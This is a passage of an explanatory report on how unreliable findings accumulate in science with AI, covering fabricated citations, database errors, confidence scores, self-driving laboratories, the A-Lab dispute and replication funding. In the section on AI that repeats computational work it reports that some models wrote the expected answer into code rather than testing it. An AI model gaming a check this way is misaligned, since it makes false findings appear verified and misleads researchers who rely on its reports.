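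She attributes the answers to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But the first answers came within weeks of the first posts, which is very fast for training, so those chatbots may have found the pages through a live search. That would make the error easier to correct, because a search engine can drop a withdrawn paper immediately, while a model may retain what it learned until its developer retrains it.

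The claim then entered a peer-reviewed paper. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this finding, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source. The fake disease didn't affect their measurements, but it made their explanation look better supported. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation in turn made chatbots treat bixonimania as more credible. If so, the claim and the paper strengthened each other, though nobody had examined a patient for bixonimania.

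Correction was slow. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), came 16 months after the paper and points to three irrelevant references in it, including the one to the fictitious disease. The study's authors disagreed with the decision. *Nature* described the experiment a week later, and three days after that the server marked the second preprint *Withdrawn*, nearly two years after posting it. Several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. An ordinary false finding has no inventor who knows it is false and plans to say so.

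The case shows that false claims can spread this way, but not how often they do. The team chose a word that appeared nowhere else, so the chatbots had no accurate sources to set against the fake ones. With a false claim about diabetes, they would have had thousands of better papers to draw on. There is also no sign that the experiment injured anyone.

Invented references are better evidence that people cite work without reading it, because nobody can read a paper that doesn't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published biomedical papers. In one paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

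Such references can also become a study's data. In September 2026 a journal withdrew a systematic review of small language models in healthcare by Khalpey, King and Abraham. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), reports that 25 of the 35 studies in the review matched no identifiable source. The review's tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". The reviewers and editors missed the labels, and the journal acted after a reader raised concerns.

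### Errors in databases

Databases can spread errors too, and biologists documented this long before language models. Nobody has tested the function of most known proteins in a laboratory. Instead, software finds the most similar protein in a database and copies its label, which may itself be a copy. If each copying step has a 95% chance of being right, a label copied five times in a row has only a 77% chance of being right.

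In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes and colleagues checked the labels of 37 well-studied families of enzymes in four databases. In the database that experts curated by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes. In one of those, the error rate rose between 1993 and 2005. This is probably the closest precedent for what AI may do elsewhere, because sequencing machines were producing new entries far faster than laboratories could test them. The curated database shows that the errors were avoidable, but only with a lot of skilled work.

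In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) calls the wider problem "epistemic pollution", meaning plausible but unreliable material in the literature, citation records and the data that train AI. Like Achim, Ma argues that AI removes much of the effort that used to filter out weak papers, but readers who want to check a paper still have to reconstruct its argument from the prose. More accurate models wouldn't solve this alone, because paper mills and careless authors could go on using worse ones. The argument is persuasive about how such material gets into the literature, but is weaker evidence of how much anyone relies on it.

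### Predictions with confidence scores

People can safely use some predictions without checking each one, if they know how likely each is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the predictions are correct, so that about 95% of predictions with a score of 95% are right. Suppose a system with calibrated scores makes 1,000 predictions, half with a score of 95% and half with a score of 55%. About 25% of all the predictions will be wrong, but someone who uses only the high-scoring half can expect about 5% to be wrong, without testing any of them.

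AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. It gives each amino acid's predicted position a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and biologists generally disregard the predicted shape where scores are below 50. In the predictions for human proteins released in 2021, about 36% of amino acids scored above 90. According to Google DeepMind, researchers value the system partly because they can use these scores to judge when they need another method.

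Experiments are still necessary, but the scores make each one more useful. Laboratories had already determined more than 100,000 protein structures, so developers could compare predictions with them and find out what a score of 90 meant. They could then use that knowledge to interpret the scores of over 200 million predictions. Most AI-generated hypotheses have no comparable collection of known answers. Google DeepMind considers calibration for open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem, so a language model's statement that it is 90% sure of a disease mechanism deserves much less trust.

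Even good confidence scores have limits. In 2023 Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that about 10% of the highest-confidence predictions had errors large enough to make those parts useless for detailed work such as drug design. That error rate may be acceptable to a biologist choosing which experiment to run, but not to a company about to spend millions on a drug. A score also covers only what the model predicts. GNoME, for example, predicts whether a crystal is stable, not whether a chemist can make it. And when a paper or a chatbot repeats a prediction without its score, readers can't tell whether it was a guess or nearly certain.

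### How to tell whether they are piling up in use

Counts of papers and fabricated references measure how much unreliable material exists. To measure how much people rely on it, researchers could draw a random sample of new clinical trials, medical guidelines and patents each year, list the earlier findings each one depended on, and check whether an independent team had replicated them. If the unreplicated share rose from 60% to 75%, a sample of about 150 findings from each year would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers would also need to estimate the total number of findings relied on, because the share could stay the same while the number of unreplicated findings doubled.

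Researchers could make similar measurements for databases. The Gene Ontology, a large catalogue of what genes do, already records whether each entry comes from an experiment or from software, so researchers could count how many later studies depend on entries that only software supports. For AI systems, only the companies that run them can measure which papers the models retrieve when real users ask medical or scientific questions. The companies could publish those figures, along with how many of the papers have been retracted or contain results that other teams failed to replicate.

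Even a clear rise in unreplicated premises would not prove that harm was increasing, because AI might also have improved the hypotheses. Laboratories would have to replicate a random subset of the sample to find out.

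## Raising testing capacity and slowing the inflow

If laboratories could run more experiments, fewer hypotheses would wait for a test. Publishing fewer weak papers would reduce the number of false findings in circulation. Governments and companies are spending heavily on new laboratories, while attempts to limit what people publish are newer and much smaller.

### Laboratories that run themselves

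In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. One of the best known is A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic materials. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how robots there mix powdered ingredients into a slurry, bake it and scan the product with X-rays to find out what formed. An AI agent then interprets the scan and proposes the next round. If a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

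Many of these laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the result of every experiment the robots could run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software picks an experiment that looks promising or would reduce the uncertainty, the robots run it, and the software updates the model with the result. This method suits problems where each experiment is expensive and the number of possible recipes is very large.

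The robots can be much faster than people. *Infrastructure First* (2026) estimates that a chemist working by hand rarely runs more than about ten reactions a day. The table compares that rate with figures from the same paper, Scientific American, Chemistry World (2024) and *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a review of automated chemistry.

| What goes in | What comes out | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
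| powders, at A-Lab | baked compounds and X-ray scans | 21 experiments a day in 2023 |
| metal alloy powders | measurements of how well each works as a catalyst | 30 catalysts in two hours |
| ingredients for thin films | finished films | up to 6,048 a day |
| cells and test substances, at the drug company Recursion | microscope images | up to 2.2 million experiments a week |

These speeds aren't comparable, because one of Recursion's experiments is one of 1,536 tiny wells on a plate, while one of A-Lab's involves baking a sample in a furnace. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a speed also state how long each batch takes, how many machines run in parallel, and what failed attempts cost. Few published figures include all of this.

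The equipment is expensive, though the price varies a lot. According to Scientific American, a system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle cost $1 million and needs two specialists to run it. A general-purpose system that the US government bought from Ginkgo Bioworks for a national laboratory in Washington State cost $47 million.

### What the robots can and can't test

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who has built automated laboratories, thinks chemistry has plenty of ideas but too little ability to make and test them. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026), he calls this the "execution gap" and describes today's best automated laboratories as "fenced-in explorers". They work quickly within a range of experiments that their builders defined in advance, and they can only pursue hypotheses that their equipment can test. Many useful molecules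 lie outside that range. Some take months or years to make, and robots have trouble with sticky powders and thick liquids.

Automation raises testing capacity very unevenly. If AI produces 1,000 hypotheses and a robotic laboratory is equipped to test only 100 of them, making the robots ten times faster does nothing for the other 900. Automation could even distort research, because scientists may favour questions that a machine can answer overnight. Coley argues that the measure of success should be how quickly a laboratory learns, rather than how many experiments it runs.

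In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an AI agent to a system that runs chemical reactions in a continuous flow. Over five days and 23 experiments, the agent raised the yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the desired product, from 30% to 59%. Its campaign cost less in total than one directed by people, even with a substantial computing bill, and used much less starting material. The conditions it settled on also used material more efficiently. But this was one comparison, and other reactions might give a different result.

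The agent also ran a second platform, which measures how a drop of liquid sits on a surface. It aimed for a contact angle within one degree of 65 degrees. Partway through, the agent noticed that the measurements had gone wrong, corrected the fault and reached 67.8 degrees. It then concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't get any closer to the target, which saves a laboratory from running more experiments that would fail.

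Möller and colleagues describe a search for a catalyst in which human experts spent 34.7 hours on reasoning over 160 experiments, while an AI agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. But the agent tried a narrow range of recipes and made errors that only human inspection caught, and the experts found a catalyst that was more active on average. Möller and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers gave AI agents shuffled results instead of the real ones, and the agents performed about as well as before. Those agents had been choosing experiments from prior knowledge and learning almost nothing from the results, so more testing capacity would help them little.

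Laboratories could also test more by replacing some expensive measurements with cheap ones. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, plan to use a quick hardness test to predict how much pulling force a metal part can withstand, and to run the full test only when the prediction is uncertain. If the quick test costs $10, the full test costs $200, and one part in five needs both, the average cost per part falls from $200 to $50, so the same budget covers four times as many parts. However, the cheap test can miss some faults. Hur and Lee give the example of hidden pores, which can make a part break without softening its surface. They have not yet reported results.

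Most of this work aims to find better recipes, but robots could also be good at replication. A robot's program has to specify every step, so it records the method far more completely than a typical paper does. Such records would have prevented much of the cancer biology project's trouble with missing methods. Robots are also consistent. The contact-angle platform's measurements varied 20% to 62% less than conventional ones. But a second laboratory using the same robot and program would repeat any error built into them.

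### The A-Lab dispute

Faster experiments also produce more results to check, as A-Lab's first major paper shows. In November 2023 the A-Lab team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted over 17 days. The team presented the 41 as new materials.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious objections on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a fuller analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, March 2024).

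One objection concerned how A-Lab identified its products. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software calculates the pattern that a mixture of compounds would produce, then adjusts the calculated mixture until its pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is hard because different compounds can have similar patterns and a sample often contains more than one compound. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated analysis was at a "completely novice human level" and had misidentified some of the products.

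The other objection was that the materials weren't new. In an ordered compound of two metals, each metal has its own set of positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one the two metals share the same positions at random. Ordered compounds are much easier to simulate, so the A-Lab team's calculations predicted only those. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, pointed out that many of A-Lab's products had identical X-ray patterns. The AI had classified them as different materials because their ingredients differed.

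Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In a correction *Nature* published more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, accept that readers could misunderstand their claims of novelty. They say they meant the materials were new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. That leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%, down from the 71% they first reported.

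In the correction, the original team concedes most of the argument about novelty. The correction is less conclusive about the data because the team did the re-analysis itself, although reviewers assessed it. The 36 correct identifications are also hard to reconcile with the critics' view that most of the products were disordered versions of known compounds.

A-Lab's robots produced the results in 17 days, but correcting them took people more than two years. At its 2023 rate, A-Lab would claim about 880 compounds a year if it ran continuously. If a chemist needed a day to re-analyse each one, checking this one laboratory's output would take four people working full-time. Better software should reduce that work, but Latturner advised in 2024 that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made.

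Even if A-Lab identified every material correctly, it couldn't catch up with GNoME's predictions. A hundred laboratories working at A-Lab's 2023 rate would need about three years to try making all 381,000 predicted crystals.

### What money can't speed up

Automation and larger budgets remove some of the limits on testing, but not those set by biology or by the number of people who have a disease.

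| Limit | What more money can do |
|---|---|
| instruments, robots and laboratory space | buy more |
| trained staff | hire more, after years of training |
| chemicals, cells and animals | buy or breed more |
| the time cells take to grow or reactions take to finish | run more at once, though each takes as long as before |
| the course of a disease | study more people at once, but late effects still appear late |
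| patients who are eligible and willing | reach more of them, up to the number who are ill |

Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, acknowledges that they suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. But a laboratory can run many slow experiments at once. If a cell experiment takes three weeks, a laboratory with 1,000 cultures can finish 1,000 experiments in that time. Running experiments in parallel helps much less when each one depends on the one before, because ten successive three-week rounds take 30 weeks however many incubators the laboratory has.

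The number of available patients is the hardest limit to raise. Suppose 2,000 people a year develop a certain liver disease and 5% of them join a trial. That provides 100 volunteers a year, so a trial that needs 320 takes more than three years to fill. If AI helps find ten promising drugs instead of one, recruiting for ten separate trials would take 32 years. More hospitals and better outreach might raise participation to 20%, which would cut this to eight years. If all ten drugs also shared one placebo group, the trials would need 1,760 patients instead of 3,200, and recruitment would take less than four and a half years. Even then, the last patients to join would need at least a year of follow-up.

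Doctors can sometimes shorten the follow-up by measuring an early sign of disease instead of waiting to see who becomes seriously ill. The test is then less decisive, because an improvement in the early sign doesn't always lead to better health.

### Public money for testing and replication

The largest new public programme for automated testing in the United States is a network of laboratories that scientists can use remotely. The National Science Foundation originally offered up to $100 million for it, but in July 2026 it awarded $380 million over four years to 20 teams. The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation, is adding more than $20 million. The laboratories will cover fields from biotechnology to metals and electronics. Boston University received $20 million to expand a laboratory that processed 6,000 COVID tests a day during the pandemic. The university wants to make ordering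 an experiment about as easy as asking a chatbot a question (Boston University, 2026).

The network is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in science. The mission includes the $47 million Ginkgo system and aims to connect AI models with the national laboratories' experimental facilities and data. NSF is also contributing more than $80 million for scientific data systems.

Most of this money will pay for new experiments. NSF describes a cycle in which AI proposes hypotheses, robots test them, and the data lead to further hypotheses. This cycle should shorten the queue of untested hypotheses in the fields the network covers, but it will also add findings that nobody has repeated. Astera's money is more relevant to checking findings, because it will support shared data standards and the rapid publication of results. NSF could also reserve a fixed share of the robots' time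 for repeating other laboratories' work.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has spent much less on replication. In 2024 it began paying contract laboratories to repeat studies. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* welcomed the programme but criticised its design. The programme offered only $50,000 per study, slightly less than the cancer biology project spent on an average paper. In practice, scientists could only nominate their own work, so those with most to hide were the least likely to apply. NIH also promised not to publish a result without the original investigator's consent. Scientists have good reason to keep failures private, so the published replications would be a biased selection even if every replication were sound. An NIH summary from May 2026 lists eight completed replication projects by one contract laboratory.

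NIH staff have proposed a far larger programme, R3PEATS, with a budget of $161.71 million over five years. After an advisory council asked for more detail in January 2026, they revised the plan and put it to a council vote in May. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) makes the nine planned awards conditional on available funds.

| Part of R3PEATS | Awards | Five-year budget |
|---|---|---|
| Replication centres | 4 | $74.4 million |
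| Trials of new incentives and measures | 3 | $40.25 million |
| Education and outreach | 1 | $24.37 million |
| Coordination, review and small replication grants | 1 | $18.94 million |
| NIH staff and workshops | – | $3.75 million |

The centres would spend the first year planning and start replications in the second. Other scientists would suggest studies, and a committee of outside experts would choose among them based on feasibility and likely impact. The centres would decide what counts as success before each experiment. NIH's *R3PEATS* also promises a public database of the results, which would fix the worst fault of the earlier programme.

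The proposal doesn't say how many studies the centres would repeat, but the budget sets a rough limit. From the second year they would receive $16.8 million a year, enough to replicate about 320 papers at the cancer project's average cost if they spent it on nothing else. The audit costs that Barnett and colleagues calculated imply that NIH funds about 94,000 papers a year, so the centres could repeat about one in 300. Cheaper experiments would allow more replications, but R3PEATS still could not repeat most of what NIH funds. Its value would depend on choosing the right studies and learning why some of them fail. Because the committee would favour feasible, high-impact work, the results would not show how reliable the rest of the literature is.

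### AI that repeats computational work

AI can do much of the checking when an experiment runs entirely on a computer. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from papers on machine learning and AI for science. They hid one figure in each paper and gave the agent an hour and a small share of a graphics processor to rebuild the experiment, usually in a simpler form. An AI judge scored Faraday above two leading general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, though the experts didn't agree closely with one another either. In some attempts that Falck and colleagues examined, the other models had written the expected answer into the code instead of testing it, which could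 make a false finding appear to replicate. Faraday also failed on several papers that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence that the original research is flawed. For now, such an agent is better at picking out papers for a person to examine than at deciding which ones are wrong.

### Making papers easier to check

Building more laboratories or hiring more reviewers would add capacity, but each paper would take as much work to check as before. Ma, who warned that AI makes weak papers easier to write but not much easier to check, wants authors to do more of the checking in advance.

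Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint", a map of the paper's argument, alongside each paper. The idea comes from mathematics, where teams split a long proof into small statements that different people can check separately. In a blueprint, each claim, assumption and piece of evidence is a box, and labelled arrows show which boxes support or contradict others. A reviewer who doubts a claim can go straight to the evidence for it and attach an objection. Software can warn about simple faults, such as a claim that is marked as supported but has no evidence linked to it.

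For the invented trial of a blood-pressure drug, the main claim would be that the drug reduces liver scarring. One box would hold the results for the 200 patients, and another would hold the assumption that leaving out those who quit early didn't bias the comparison. A statistician could check that assumption without reading the rest of the paper.

The saving depends on how many people check the work. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each careful reader one hour, it saves time overall only if more than ten such readers use it. A clinical guideline would easily have that many, but most papers probably wouldn't. Nobody has yet measured how long a blueprint takes to write or how much time it saves each reader, and Ma calls the benefit a hypothesis that still needs testing.

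Ma expects AI agents to do much of the work of making blueprints, which would make authors more willing to adopt them. But if an agent can produce a blueprint in minutes, having to provide one won't deter someone who is mass-producing weak papers. Ma accepts that people could fake blueprints, and argues only that some contradictions would be easier to spot. A blueprint also can't show whether the data are right. If the drug and placebo labels were swapped, every arrow in the blueprint could be in place and the claim would still be false.

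### Limits on what people can submit

The other approach is to make publication harder. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server for that field, stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review. Surveys summarise existing research, so a language model can produce one without running experiments. Ma cites a commentary that compared the influx of AI-written surveys to a "DDoS attack", in which attackers overwhelm a website with traffic.

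Such rules can also block good work. A student's careful survey now has to wait for a journal or conference, which can take months, and in a fast-moving field it may be out of date by then. The rule also shifts the checking to peer reviewers, who are already overloaded. According to a study Ma cites, AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference.

Whether a limit on submissions does more good than harm depends on whom it deters. Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers, 200 of them good, and reviewers have time to read 400.

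| Rule | Good papers submitted | Weak papers submitted | Good papers that reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, reviewers pick at random | 200 | 800 | 80 |
| Deters 20% of good papers and 70% of weak ones | 160 | 240 | 160 |
| Deters 60% of both | 80 | 320 | 80 |

The first limit blocks 40 good papers but doubles the number that reviewers read, while the second blocks 120 and gains nothing. If reviewers had time for all 1,000 papers, either limit would only do harm. A flat fee or a cap on submissions could easily resemble the second limit, because a paper mill can pay the fee or spread its papers over many names, while a student with no grant may give up. A requirement that is easy for honest authors to meet but hard for others, such as providing the original data and a record of every analysis, is more likely to resemble the first.

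Funders are trying screening methods that are hard to pass using AI. Google DeepMind reports that Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted grant applicants. Interviews test whether applicants understand their own proposals, but they take up experts' time and may favour experienced scientists.

Limits on publication don't reduce the number of untested hypotheses, since scientists can still generate them privately. They could also skew the published record, because a scientist who may submit only three papers a year will probably choose the three most exciting results and leave the negative ones unpublished. False claims are more likely to become accepted when negative results are missing, so any limit should exempt replications and negative results.
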